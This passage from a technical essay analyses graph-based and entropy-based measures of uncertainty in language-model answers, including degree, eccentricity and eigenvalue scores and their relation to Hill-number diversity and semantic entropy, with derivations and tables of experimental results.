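- C_AdjRad is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the graph's similarity matrix with zeros on the diagonal, which simplifies to √(Σ sᵢ²).
- C_LapRad is the largest eigenvalue of the unnormalised Laplacian, D − W. It ranges from 0 to M + 1.

In the paper's example, the target answer names Stansfield Turner as a former director of the CIA. Two references also name Turner and have similarities of 0.88 and 0.77 to the target. One reference that names George H. W. Bush has a similarity of 0.08. C_Density is 0.58, C_AdjRad is 1.17 and C_LapRad is 2.54.

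The two eigenvalue scores are higher for a few strong matches than for many weak ones with the same average similarity. If three of nine references agree completely with the target and the other six have nothing in common with it, C_Density is 0.33, C_AdjRad is 1.73 and C_LapRad is 4. If all nine have a similarity of 1/3, C_Density is still 0.33, but C_AdjRad falls to 1 and C_LapRad to 3.33. Squaring the weights makes intermediate similarities count for less, which could help if they mostly reflect the NLI model's uncertainty.

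Li, Chen and colleagues tested the scores on five models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each question they generated ten answers, took the first as the target and used the other nine as references. GPT-4 judged whether the target was correct. The table shows the AUROC in percent for two of the models.

| Model | Dataset | Deg | C_Density | C_AdjRad | C_LapRad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | BioASQ | 74.88 | 78.32 | 78.18 | 78.28 |
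| Llama 3.2 3B | Natural Questions | 74.18 | 77.81 | 78.23 | 78.00 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SciQ | 65.85 | 76.61 | 78.14 | 77.09 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | TriviaQA | 72.65 | 77.04 | 77.72 | 77.21 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | BioASQ | 66.88 | 72.85 | 73.17 | 73.00 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | Natural Questions | 74.34 | 78.88 | 79.19 | 79.03 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | SciQ | 77.22 | 82.58 | 82.44 | 82.63 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | TriviaQA | 83.26 | 90.17 | 90.06 | 90.19 |

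C_Density is C_Deg without the self-similarity. With ten answers, C_Deg = (1 + 9 × C_Density)/10, so the two rank the targets identically and must have the same AUROC. But C_Density beats the Deg in the table by 3.4 to 10.8 points, so that Deg can't be the target's C_Deg computed from the same ten answers and the same weights. It is most likely U_Deg. If so, the gain comes from judging an answer by its own support instead of by the spread of all the answers, as Lin and colleagues had already recommended. The gain would then not be strong support for star graphs.

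The two new eigenvalue scores add little. C_AdjRad is between 0.1 points worse and 1.5 points better than C_Density, and C_LapRad is always within half a point of C_Density.

The scores require only what Deg requires, plus a choice of target. However, Li, Chen and colleagues generated the answers with diverse beam search, which builds several answers in parallel and penalises each one for resembling the earlier ones. This requires control over how the model selects tokens, which customers of commercial models rarely have. The search also produces references that are not independent random draws, so their average similarity to the target no longer estimates how similar a fresh sample would be.

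BiG-SURE, a method from August 2026, samples answers at two temperatures and builds a bipartite graph in which every edge joins an answer from one temperature to an answer from the other. The graph therefore leaves out each answer's similarity to itself. Unlike Deg, BiG-SURE needs a second set of answers and control over the temperature.

### A graph network trained on correct and wrong answers

Answers with a C_Deg of 0.9 might be right 70% of the time on hard questions and 99% on easy ones, so the score needs rescaling before it can serve as a probability. A common method is Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, and another is isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases.

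Any such rescaling gives the same probability to all answers with the same C_Deg, even if their graphs are very different. For example, an answer can have a C_Deg of about 0.5 because half of the sample matches it exactly, or because it is partly similar to every answer. *Graph-based Confidence Calibration for Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains a graph neural network to use the whole graph. Each node in the network repeatedly combines its own features with those of its neighbours, giving more weight to stronger edges.

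The method draws 30 answers per question and converts each into a vector with Sentence-BERT, a model that gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. Each answer is a node in the graph, and the weight of the edge between two answers is the cosine similarity of their vectors. A clustering algorithm then sorts the answers into groups and numbers the groups from largest to smallest. Each node's only feature is its group number. The network outputs the probability that each answer is correct. It never receives the text of the answers, so it should transfer more easily to other subjects.

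The table compares the network with Lin and colleagues' graph-based approach on answers from Llama 3 8B. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are binned by confidence, so lower is better. The rescaled column gives the better result from Platt scaling or isotonic regression.

| Dataset | AUROC, graph score | AUROC, network | ECE, graph score | ECE, rescaled | ECE, network |
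|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.842 | 0.864 | 0.076 | 0.049 | 0.035 |
| CoQA | 0.762 | 0.768 | 0.110 | 0.042 | 0.013 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.667 | 0.732 | 0.239 | 0.088 | 0.037 |
| HotpotQA | 0.783 | 0.815 | 0.097 | 0.087 | 0.023 |

The network is better calibrated on all four datasets, even after rescaling. The gain in ranking is smaller, and on CoQA it is within the margin of error. Using several GPT-4 rewordings of the question to generate the 30 answers made almost no difference.

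Unlike Deg, the network has to be trained on a large set of questions with known answers. On TriviaQA, Li, Wang and colleagues found that training it on 100 samples gave an AUROC of 0.812 and an ECE of 0.082, both worse than the untrained graph score. With 500 samples it matched the graph score's AUROC, and it took 1,000 to do slightly better than the rescaled graph score on both measures.

The network also loses much of its calibration on unfamiliar data. After training on TriviaQA, it had an ECE of 0.077 on CoQA and 0.16 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.013 and 0.037 when it trained on those datasets. It still beat the Platt-scaled graph score in most of these transfer tests, but the comparison is doubtful. The graph score's AUROC on TriviaQA answers from another model, Vicuna, was 0.79 in the main experiment but 0.53 in the transfer test. Platt scaling with a rising curve can't change the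 order of the answers, so fitting it on different data shouldn't have affected the AUROC.

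## Eccentricity: distance from the centre of the answers

Deg is based on an answer's total similarity to the others. The eccentricity scores, Ecc, represent the sampled answers as points in a space and measure how far each one lies from the centre. As *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (2025) explains, users can't access a black-box model's embeddings, the vectors it uses internally to represent text. Lin and colleagues therefore compute the positions from the eigenvectors of the similarity graph's normalised Laplacian, L.

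### Coordinates from eigenvectors

An eigenvector of L has one entry per answer, so it can serve as a coordinate axis, with each entry giving the position of one answer. The formula behind the theorem on zero eigenvalues shows which eigenvectors make useful axes. If f is an eigenvector of length 1 with eigenvalue λ, then

λ = ½ Σ w(i, j) (fᵢ/√dᵢ − fⱼ/√dⱼ)².

If λ is small, every term on the right must be small. Two answers with a high similarity must then have nearly the same value of fᵢ/√dᵢ, so they lie close together on the axis. An eigenvector with a large eigenvalue can put similar answers far apart.

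The calculation has four steps:

1. Find the eigenvectors of L, scaled to length 1 and at right angles to each other.
2. Keep the k eigenvectors u₁, …, u_k whose eigenvalues are below a cutoff.
3. Give answer j the coordinates vⱼ = (u₁,ⱼ, …, u_k,ⱼ), which are its entries in those eigenvectors.
4. Subtract the average of all m points, so that the centre is at zero: v′ⱼ = vⱼ − (1/m) Σ vᵢ.

The two scores are

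C_Ecc(x, sⱼ) = −‖v′ⱼ‖

U_Ecc(x) = √(Σ ‖v′ⱼ‖²),

where ‖v′ⱼ‖ is the distance of answer j from the centre. The minus sign makes confidence highest, at 0, for an answer exactly at the centre. U_Ecc is the length of the long vector formed by stacking all m offsets on top of each other.

Lin and colleagues tuned the cutoff between 0.4 and 0.9. The Laplacian of the five Zeus answers has eigenvalues 0, 0.27, 0.73, 0.97 and 0.98, so a cutoff from 0.4 to 0.7 keeps two eigenvectors, and a cutoff of 0.8 or 0.9 keeps three.

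| Answer | C_Ecc, two eigenvectors | C_Ecc, three eigenvectors | C_Deg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympia | −0.28 | −0.40 | 0.66 |
| Zeus was the patron god of Olympia, Greece | −0.27 | −0.31 | 0.67 |
| It was Olympia | −0.28 | −0.40 | 0.66 |
| Greece | −0.04 | −0.89 | 0.50 |
| Corinth | −0.87 | −0.89 | 0.27 |

U_Ecc is 1.00 with two eigenvectors and 1.41 with three.

With two eigenvectors, "Greece" gets the highest confidence of the five answers, although it isn't a city. The second eigenvector puts the Olympia answers at about −0.21, "Greece" at 0.03 and "Corinth" at 0.93. The average is 0.07, so "Greece" is almost at the centre. A vague answer that partly agrees with two sides can end up there even when most of the answers are elsewhere. Adding the third eigenvector separates "Greece" from the rest and lowers its confidence to about the same level as that of "Corinth". Deg ranks "Greece" fourth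 and doesn't require choosing a cutoff.

### Separate groups

The scores have simple formulas when similarity is hard and transitive. The answers then form k groups with no edges between them, and L has k eigenvalues of 0 and m − k eigenvalues of 1. Any cutoff between 0 and 1 keeps exactly k eigenvectors.

We can choose one eigenvector per group. For a group of n answers, it has the entry 1/√n for each member and 0 for every other answer. Lin and colleagues' appendix uses the same construction. (Other choices of eigenvectors only rotate or reflect the points, which leaves the distances unchanged.)

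An answer in a group of size n therefore has one non-zero coordinate, 1/√n, and its squared distance from the origin is 1/n. The centre's coordinate for a group of size n is n × (1/√n)/m = √n/m. The squares of these coordinates are n/m², and since the group sizes add up to m, the centre's squared distance from the origin is 1/m. The dot product of the answer's point and the centre is (1/√n)(√n/m) = 1/m. The squared distance between them is then

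‖v′ⱼ‖² = 1/n − 2/m + 1/m = 1/n − 1/m,

so C_Ecc = −√(1/n − 1/m). Each group contributes n(1/n − 1/m) = 1 − n/m to the sum of squares in U_Ecc. Adding this up over the k groups gives k − 1, so U_Ecc = √(k − 1).

For example, suppose that eight of ten answers agree and the other two differ from them and from each other. The eight each have a squared distance of 1/8 − 1/10 = 0.025, so their C_Ecc is −0.16. The other two each have a squared distance of 1 − 1/10 = 0.9 and a C_Ecc of −0.95. The squared distances add up to 8 × 0.025 + 2 × 0.9 = 2, so U_Ecc is √2, or 1.41, which matches √(3 − 1).

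C_Ecc gives more confidence to answers in larger groups, as does C_Deg, which is n/m here. With a fixed number of answers, the two measures rank all answers identically and so have the same AUROC. U_Ecc, however, depends only on the number of groups, so it ranks questions exactly as NumSet does. For example, it is 1 for both a nine-to-one split and a five-to-five split. In the nine-to-one split, the nine answers together contribute 0.1 to the sum of squares and the lone answer contributes 0.9. In the five-to-five split, each group contributes 0.5.

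### Why U_Ecc mostly counts eigenvalues

Soft similarity changes less than one might expect. Each of the k eigenvectors has length 1, so the squares of all their entries add up to k. This is also the sum of the squared distances of the m points from the origin. Moving the centre to zero reduces the sum by m times the squared distance of the centre from the origin. Call this reduction p:

U_Ecc² = k − p.

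To see how large p can be, let e be the list of m numbers that are all 1/√m, which also has length 1. The centre's coordinate on axis i is the average entry of uᵢ, or (uᵢ · e)/√m. Hence

p = Σ (uᵢ · e)²,

where the sum runs over the k eigenvectors. This is the squared length of the projection of e onto the space that they span. A projection can't be longer than the original vector, so p is between 0 and 1, and

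√(k − 1) ≤ U_Ecc ≤ √k.

The score is usually close to the lower limit. The entries of the first eigenvector are proportional to the square roots of the degrees. If the degrees are similar, this eigenvector nearly coincides with e, and p is close to 1. In the Zeus example, the first eigenvector alone contributes 0.976 to p. With two eigenvectors, U_Ecc must therefore be between 1 and 1.012, whatever the second eigenvector is.

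U_Ecc is thus mainly a count of the eigenvalues below the cutoff. It counts each of these as 1 and ignores the rest, whereas EigV adds 1 − λ for each eigenvalue. The exact positions of the points only distinguish between questions with the same count.

If only the first eigenvector has an eigenvalue below the cutoff, U_Ecc measures how uneven the degrees are, so it is 0 whenever all the answers have equal degrees, even if they are only modestly similar to each other.

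The bound also shows why the number of eigenvectors should vary between questions. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) describes the coordinates as coming from the eigenvectors with the K smallest eigenvalues. If K were fixed at 3, for example, the stacked norm would be between 1.41 and 1.73 for every question, and usually close to 1.41 whether or not the model had a settled answer.

### The jump at the cutoff

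Suppose ten answers all have a similarity of 0.3 to each other. Each has a degree of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. One eigenvalue of L is 0, and the other nine are 1 − 0.7/3.7, or about 0.81. With a cutoff of 0.8, only the first eigenvector remains. It gives all ten answers the same coordinate, so U_Ecc is 0, as if the answers were identical. With a cutoff of 0.9, all ten eigenvectors remain and U_Ecc is √9 = 3, as if the answers had nothing in common. Both cutoffs are within Lin and colleagues' tuning range. EigV and U_Deg don't require a cutoff, and their values here are 2.70 and 0.63.

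More generally, if m answers all have the same similarity w and the cutoff is c, U_Ecc jumps from √(m − 1) to 0 when w reaches

c / (1 + (m − 1)(1 − c)).

| Cutoff | Jump with 5 answers | Jump with 10 answers | Jump with 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.31 |

In this case, Ecc reintroduces, at a later stage, the kind of threshold that soft similarity was meant to avoid. This threshold also depends on the number of answers. With a cutoff of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.4, five answers have a U_Ecc of 2, the maximum for five, while twenty have 0. A cutoff tuned on twenty answers may therefore be a poor choice for five.

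Real answers are rarely all equally similar to one another, so their eigenvalues are more spread out and usually cross the cutoff one at a time. Each crossing still changes U_Ecc abruptly. Moving the cutoff from 0.7 to 0.8 raises the score of the Zeus answers by 41%.

The cutoff can also help by removing small differences that may be noise. If ten mostly unrelated answers have contradiction weights of 0.95 with each other, nine eigenvalues are about 0.995, and the cutoff excludes them all. Only clear contradictions can bring an eigenvalue below 0.9. This may partly explain why Ecc with contradiction weights did well in Agnimo and colleagues' experiments, though not in all of Lin and colleagues'.

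### Three quantities called eccentricity

Not everyone who reports "eccentricity" computes the same thing. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) uses Lin and colleagues' stacked norm. Wang and Zhang instead define U_Ecc as the average distance from the centre:

(1/m) Σ ‖v′ⱼ‖

*Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* also describes the score in words as an average distance. The stacked norm instead squares the distances before adding them, so the two differ by more than scale. In the hard case, squaring makes the group sizes cancel out, while the average distance still depends on them.

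Graph theory has an older definition of eccentricity that doesn't use coordinates. The documentation of Macaulay2, a computer algebra system, defines a node's eccentricity as its greatest distance to any other node, where distance is the length of the shortest path. Li and colleagues use this definition in their study of language models as graders. They set the length of each edge to 1 minus the similarity between the two answers it connects, calculate each answer's eccentricity, and average the results.

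The table compares the three scores on ten answers with hard similarity.

| Ten answers | Stacked norm | Average distance from the centre | Average longest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 against 1 | 1 | 0.19 | 1 |
| 5 against 5 | 1 | 0.32 | 1 |
| 8, 1 and 1 | 1.41 | 0.32 | 1 |
| All differ | 3 | 0.95 | 1 |

Wang and Zhang's version treats an even split as more uncertain than a single stray answer, which seems right. It also gives the even split the same score as the 8, 1 and 1 case, whereas the stacked norm scores the three groups higher. The bound derived above doesn't hold for this version, but a looser one does. No answer can be more than 1 away from the centre, so the average distance is at least (k − 1)/m. It also can't exceed √(k/m). For ten answers and two eigenvectors, these limits are 0.10 and 0.45. The score therefore still depends on the number of eigenvectors,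 and also on the cutoff. For the ten answers with a similarity of 0.3, the average distance jumps from 0 to 0.95 as the cutoff moves from 0.8 to 0.9.

Even with soft similarity, the path-based score can't distinguish one stray answer from complete disagreement. If four of five answers agree and the fifth has a similarity of 0.05 to each of them, the score is 0.95, the same as if all five had a similarity of 0.05 to each other. On the Zeus answers, the score is 0.92, and "Greece" is again the most central answer, with a longest path of 0.80 compared with 0.95 for the other four.

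In the grading study, this score's average rank by AUROC was between 8.0 and 9.0 among 14 methods, depending on the similarity measure. That result does not apply to Lin and colleagues' Ecc, which uses neither paths nor the single most distant answer. Wang and Zhang's results are closer to the original, but if their software follows their formula, they also tested a different score.

### What the software computes

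Lin and colleagues released the UQ-NLG code with their paper. If the code follows the paper's formula, it should compute the stacked norm, and the bound then applies.

The other widely used implementation is in the LM-Polygraph library. According to its documentation page for this score, *lm_polygraph.estimators.eccentricity module*, the code computes a Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of all squared entries), which is the stacked norm rather than the average distance. By default, the similarities are entailment probabilities and the cutoff is 0.9.

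The documentation doesn't specify how the code centres the coordinates, but the bound holds for all the obvious possibilities:

- Without any centring, the norm is exactly √k.
- If the code subtracts the average point, as in Lin and colleagues' definition, the norm is between √(k − 1) and √k.
- If it subtracts from each answer's coordinates the average of that answer's own k coordinates, the norm is exactly √(k − 1), because the k eigenvectors are at right angles to each other.

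LM-Polygraph's score is therefore mostly a count of eigenvalues below 0.9, unless the user changes the cutoff. A remark in its documentation also links a lower norm to greater uncertainty, the reverse of Lin and colleagues' definition. A user can check the direction by scoring a small sample of identical answers and another of unrelated answers. The identical answers should score lower.

The same reading probably applies to the results of Agnimo and colleagues, who used this library. They found that Ecc with contradiction weights correlated only weakly with their other six top estimators. None of those six is a graph score, so the finding doesn't show that Ecc adds much to NumSet or EigV.

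## How the scores relate to cluster entropy

With hard, transitive similarity, the sampled answers fall into separate groups, and every question-level score depends only on the sizes of those groups. Let pₖ be the share of the answers in group k. NumSet and EigV both equal the number of groups, and U_Ecc ranks questions in the same order. Discrete semantic entropy is −Σ pₖ log pₖ. For Deg, an answer in group k agrees with a share pₖ of the sample, and a share pₖ of the answers are in that group. The average similarity is therefore Σ pₖ², and

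U_Deg = 1 − Σ pₖ².

Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each. Its answers to the first split 8, 1 and 1 among three meanings, and its answers to the second split 4, 3 and 3.

| Score | 8, 1 and 1 | 4, 3 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| NumSet and EigV | 3 | 3 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.64 | 1.09 |
| U_Deg | 0.34 | 0.66 |

Entropy and U_Deg reflect the clear favourite in the first sample, while NumSet and EigV do not.

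### Diversity of order 0, 1 and 2

Ecologists face the same choice when they describe how varied a forest is, with species in place of meanings. They often use a family of measures called Hill numbers:

D_q = (Σ pₖ^q)^(1/(1−q))

The order q controls how much rare species count. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) notes that order 0 gives rare species the same importance as common ones, and that higher orders are less sensitive to rare ones.

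At order 0, every term in the sum is 1, so D₀ is the number of groups, or NumSet. At order 2, the formula gives 1/Σ pₖ², which is 1/(1 − U_Deg). At order 1, the exponent 1/(1 − q) is undefined, so D₁ is the limit of D_q as q approaches 1. The logarithm of D_q is log(Σ pₖ^q)/(1 − q), and its numerator and denominator both approach 0. The ratio of their derivatives approaches −Σ pₖ log pₖ, which is discrete semantic entropy, so D₁ is the exponential of that entropy. As q approaches infinity, D_q approaches 1 divided by the largest share, which is the C_Deg of the most common answer.

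| Order | Related score | 8, 1, 1 | 4, 3, 3 | 6, 2, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | NumSet, EigV | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | Discrete semantic entropy | 1.89 | 2.97 | 2.97 |
| 2 | U_Deg | 1.52 | 2.94 | 2.38 |
| ∞ | C_Deg of the most common answer | 1.25 | 2.50 | 1.67 |

The numbers in this table are on the same scale. If a sample contains S equally common meanings, its diversity is S at every order. At order 2, the 8, 1, 1 sample is about as varied as a sample with 1.5 equally common meanings.

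Jost argues in *Entropy and diversity* that entropies are not diversities until they are converted to effective numbers. For example, in a large enough sample, U_Deg is 0.90 for ten equally common meanings and only 0.99 for a hundred, although the second case has ten times as many meanings. The conversion doesn't affect AUROC or AUARC, but it helps when setting a threshold or saying that one question is twice as uncertain as another.

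Some researchers already use these measures to study variety in language models' output rather than to decide which answers to trust. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) computes D₁ over the different claims a model makes about a topic. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) uses Rao's quadratic entropy, which is the ecologists' name for the average dissimilarity that U_Deg measures. It separates the variety within each model's responses from the differences between models.

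### Which differences matter

The last two samples in the table, 4, 3, 3 and 6, 2, 1, 1, have exactly the same discrete entropy. For ten answers in groups of size nₖ, the entropy is log 10 − (1/10) Σ nₖ log nₖ, so it depends only on the product of the terms nₖ^nₖ, which is 186,624 for both samples. NumSet is higher for 6, 2, 1, 1 because that sample has four meanings instead of three. U_Deg is higher for 4, 3, 3 because two answers picked at random from that sample are more likely to differ in meaning.

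Which ranking is more useful depends on which answer the user will see. If an application shows the most common answer, its share of the sample matters most, which is 0.6 in one case and 0.4 in the other. If it shows one of the answers at random, a natural measure is the probability that another answer agrees with it, which Σ pₖ² estimates. Both uses favour a high order. The number of different mistakes would matter more than how often the model makes them only in an unusual application.

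Low-order measures also depend more on the number of samples. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and each of ten others 1% of the time, the expected NumSet is 2.0 with ten samples, 2.8 with twenty and 7.3 with a hundred. The expected U_Deg for the same sample sizes is 0.170, 0.180 and 0.187.

Rare answers may still deserve attention, because a model that knows a fact well may almost never give a different answer. In that case, even one stray answer is a warning. Entropy is a compromise because a stray answer raises it more than it raises U_Deg, but it still depends on the sizes of the larger groups.

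### Meanings that are partly similar

None of these formulas accounts for how different the meanings are. *Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes two models whose answers form clusters of the same sizes. The first model's answers are unrelated, while the second's are similar in meaning but not equivalent. Semantic entropy is the same for both, although the second model seems less uncertain.

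Leinster and Cobbold (2012), in *Measuring diversity*, make the same complaint about ecology, where standard indices rate six species of barnacle as no less diverse than six dramatically different species. Their solution uses a matrix Z of similarities between species, with 1s on the diagonal:

D_q = (Σ pᵢ (Zp)ᵢ^(q−1))^(1/(1−q)), where (Zp)ᵢ = Σⱼ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ

They call (Zp)ᵢ the ordinariness of species i. It is the expected similarity between a member of that species and an individual chosen at random. If different species have zero similarity, (Zp)ᵢ equals pᵢ and the formula gives the Hill numbers.

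We can apply this to a language model by treating each of the m sampled answers as a species with a share of 1/m and using the similarity matrix W as Z. The answers don't need to be grouped first, because Leinster and Cobbold prove that merging identical species leaves the diversity unchanged. The ordinariness of answer i is dᵢ/m, which is its C_Deg. Diversity of any order is 1 divided by some kind of average of the C_Deg values. The table shows the results for the five Zeus answers alongside the values for strict grouping (three Olympia answers, "Greece" and "Corinth").

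| Order | Diversity | Average of C_Deg | Soft similarity | Strict groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Σ 1/dᵢ | Harmonic mean | 2.05 | 3.00 |
| 1 | exp(−(1/m) Σ log(dᵢ/m)) | Geometric mean | 1.91 | 2.59 |
| 2 | m²/Σ dᵢ = 1/(1 − U_Deg) | Ordinary mean | 1.81 | 2.27 |
| ∞ | m/max dᵢ | Maximum | 1.49 | 1.67 |

The harmonic mean is the most sensitive to small values, so an unusual answer such as "Corinth" has the greatest effect at order 0, where it contributes 0.74 of the total of 2.05.

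Soft similarity also makes the diversity depend less on the order. Between order 0 and order 2, the diversity falls by 0.73 with strict groups but only 0.23 with soft similarity. This may help explain why EigV and Deg performed so similarly in Lin and colleagues' experiments when both used entailment weights.

### A lower limit for EigV

EigV is the order-0 sum plus a correction for negative eigenvalues that is never below zero, so EigV ≥ Σ 1/dᵢ. A harmonic mean is never larger than an ordinary mean, so Σ 1/dᵢ ≥ m²/Σ dᵢ. Together, these give

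EigV ≥ 1/(1 − U_Deg).

The two sides are equal when all the answers have the same degree and W has no negative eigenvalues. Otherwise EigV is larger. In the earlier example with the vague answer, EigV is 5, the sum of inverse degrees is 4.6 and 1/(1 − U_Deg) is 3.57. The difference between 5 and 4.6 comes from negative eigenvalues, and the difference between 4.6 and 3.57 comes from unequal degrees.

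The inequality is equivalent to U_Deg ≤ 1 − 1/EigV, so a low EigV limits U_Deg. For example, a question with an EigV of 2 can't have a U_Deg above 0.5. But EigV can be high even when U_Deg is close to 0. With enough samples, a model can give one answer 99% of the time and still produce a dozen different stray answers, which raise EigV.

### Semantic nearest neighbour entropy

Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, proposed a score that turns out to be an order-1 diversity. If f(i, j) is the similarity of two answers, semantic nearest neighbour entropy (SNNE) is

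SNNE = −(1/m) Σᵢ log Σⱼ exp(f(i, j)/τ),

where τ is a scale factor. By default, τ is 1 and f is the word-overlap measure ROUGE-L, so the score needs no NLI model.

To see the connection, define new edge weights w(i, j) = exp(−(1 − f(i, j))/τ). These are 1 for identical answers and smaller for all others. The inner sum in SNNE is then e^(1/τ) times the degree of answer i, and

SNNE = log D₁ − log m − 1/τ.

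If the number of answers and τ are fixed, the last two terms are constants, so SNNE and D₁ rank questions identically. Leinster and Cobbold suggest the same exponential formula for converting distances between species into similarities.

At the default setting, even two answers with no words in common have a weight of e⁻¹, or 0.37. Ten completely different answers therefore have a D₁ of only 2.3. The scale factor also determines which other score SNNE resembles:

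- As τ becomes very large, the ranking approaches that of the average similarity, as in Deg. Nguyen and colleagues point this out.
- As τ approaches 0, only pairs with a similarity of exactly 1 keep any weight. With ROUGE-L, the ranking becomes that of the entropy over word-for-word repeats.
- If f is τ log(1/m) within a group and −∞ between groups, SNNE is exactly the discrete semantic entropy, as Nguyen and colleagues prove.

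They argue that SNNE is less sensitive to peculiar answers than the graph scores are. On the same matrix of weights, it is less sensitive than EigV, which has order 0. It is not generally less sensitive than Deg, because SNNE has order 1 and Deg has order 2, and the lower order gives more weight to unusual answers. Any advantage over Deg would have to come from the exponential, which makes close matches count for more.

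According to the formula, SNNE at τ = 100 should rank questions almost exactly as average ROUGE-L does. That is hard to reconcile with their results on questions answered by Phi-3-mini, where the AUROC was 0.83 for SNNE at that setting and 0.75 for their lexical similarity baseline, which also averages word overlap. Some of the difference must come from how they computed the overlap or chose the pairs. For example, the baseline may leave out repeated answers.

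### Two camps or ten half-agreeing answers

Two samples that look very different can have the same EigV and Deg scores. Suppose ten answers form two groups of five, with similarity 1 within each group and 0 between them. In a second sample of ten, every pair of different answers has similarity 4/9. Every answer has degree 5 in both samples, from 5 × 1 in the first and 1 + 9 × 4/9 in the second. Both samples therefore have a U_Deg of 0.5, an EigV of 2, and a diversity of 2 at every order.

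The two samples have different eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian but the same EigV. The sample with two camps has two eigenvalues of 0, which add 1 each, and eight of 1, which add nothing. The other sample has one eigenvalue of 0, which adds 1, and nine of 8/9, which add 1/9 each. Both totals are 2, so EigV does not distinguish two distinct meanings from one meaning plus many small disagreements.

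A user would want to treat these cases differently. Two camps might come from two readings of an ambiguous question, as with the Eagles' Super Bowl win, and the user could check both answers. If all the answers half agree, there are no clear candidates to check. The answers might be vague, or they might all say the same thing in a way the NLI model handles badly.

Kernel language entropy, a method from Nikitin and colleagues, uses all the eigenvalues of the unnormalised Laplacian L = D − W. It computes the heat kernel matrix e^(−tL), scales it so that its eigenvalues sum to 1, and takes the entropy of those eigenvalues. Each Laplacian eigenvalue λ gets a weight proportional to e^(−tλ) before the entropy is taken, so the smallest eigenvalues get the most weight.

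| Score | Two camps of five | All pairs at 4/9 |
|---|---|---|
| U_Deg | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| EigV | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Discrete entropy, threshold below 4/9 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Discrete entropy, threshold above 4/9 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| U_Ecc, cutoff 0.8 | 1.00 | 0 |
| U_Ecc, cutoff 0.9 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| SNNE as a diversity, τ = 1 | 1.46 | 1.62 |
| Kernel language entropy, t = 0.3 | 2.04 | 2.15 |
| Kernel language entropy, t = 1 | 0.85 | 0.53 |

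For SNNE, the entries of W serve as f. All the scores below EigV distinguish the samples, but they differ on which is more uncertain. For discrete entropy, Ecc and kernel language entropy, the answer depends on a setting the user must choose. Using more of the spectrum therefore adds information but doesn't determine how to rank the samples by uncertainty.

### Ties

Five answers can split into groups in only seven ways, so discrete entropy has only seven possible values.

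| Split | 5 | 4, 1 | 3, 2 | 3, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 1 | 2, 1, 1, 1 | All differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Entropy** | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.33 | 1.61 |
| **U_Deg** | 0 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

Entropy and U_Deg rank the seven splits in the same order, so with five answers and hard groups they always have the same AUROC. If discrete entropy and Deg perform differently in an experiment with five answers per question, such as Wang and Zhang's, the difference must come from how each method judges similarity, not from the choice between order 1 and order 2.

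Ten answers can split into clusters with 42 different combinations of sizes, which give 39 different values of entropy, 27 of U_Deg and 10 of NumSet. In a test with thousands of questions, many will therefore have tied scores. Soft scores can take almost any value, so they rarely tie unless the answers are identical word for word.

This can improve a soft score's AUROC even if it ranks the groups no better. AUROC counts a tie between a correct and a wrong answer as half a success. Suppose all the samples agree in meaning for 60% of the correctly answered questions and 20% of the wrongly answered ones. Then 12% of correct–wrong pairs are tied at an entropy of 0, and they contribute 6 percentage points to the AUROC. A soft score that puts 70% of those pairs in the right order would get 8.4 points from them, a gain of 2.4 points.

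The gain might reflect real information, since an answer that a model repeats word for word may be more likely to be correct than one it rephrases each time. But the gain would not show that partial agreement between different meanings is useful, which is the usual argument for soft similarity. A fairer comparison would use word overlap to break ties in discrete entropy, or report the AUROC separately for pairs of questions that have different discrete entropy.

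Ties also occur at the other extreme, when every answer is in its own group. Discrete entropy is then log m, no matter how closely the answers are related. Nguyen and colleagues found that separate groups for every answer become more likely as answers get longer. For Llama 3.1 8B on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the rank correlation between average answer length and the number of groups was 0.83.

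In an experiment by Chen and colleagues with Qwen2.5-32B, the tenth of questions with the highest semantic entropy and the tenth with the highest EigV had only about 24% of their questions in common, compared with 10% for two random selections. Ties may contribute to such disagreements, because if more than a tenth of the questions share the highest entropy, the choice of which ones to include is arbitrary.

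### What token probabilities add

Unlike the graph scores, likelihood-weighted semantic entropy can correct for an unrepresentative sample. If a model gives one meaning 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the rarer one will appear at least twice in five samples about 8% of the time, making up at least 40% of the sample. Token probabilities can show that its true probability is much lower, which can't be determined from the five texts alone.

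In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) make this point more generally. They rank the stages at which one can observe uncertainty by how much information each carries, and place token probabilities above meanings. Given a rule for which texts mean the same thing, the probabilities of all possible texts determine the probabilities of the meanings, but not the other way round.

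Semantic entropy discards some of the information in the token probabilities. Suppose a model gives ten identical answers to each of two questions, and the probability of the repeated answer is 0.99 for the first question and 0.75 for the second. Ten samples would all give the second answer only about 6% of the time, so this sample makes the model look more certain than it is. The token probabilities differ between the two questions, but semantic entropy rescales the group probabilities to sum to 1. Each question has only one group, so the entropy is 0 for both.

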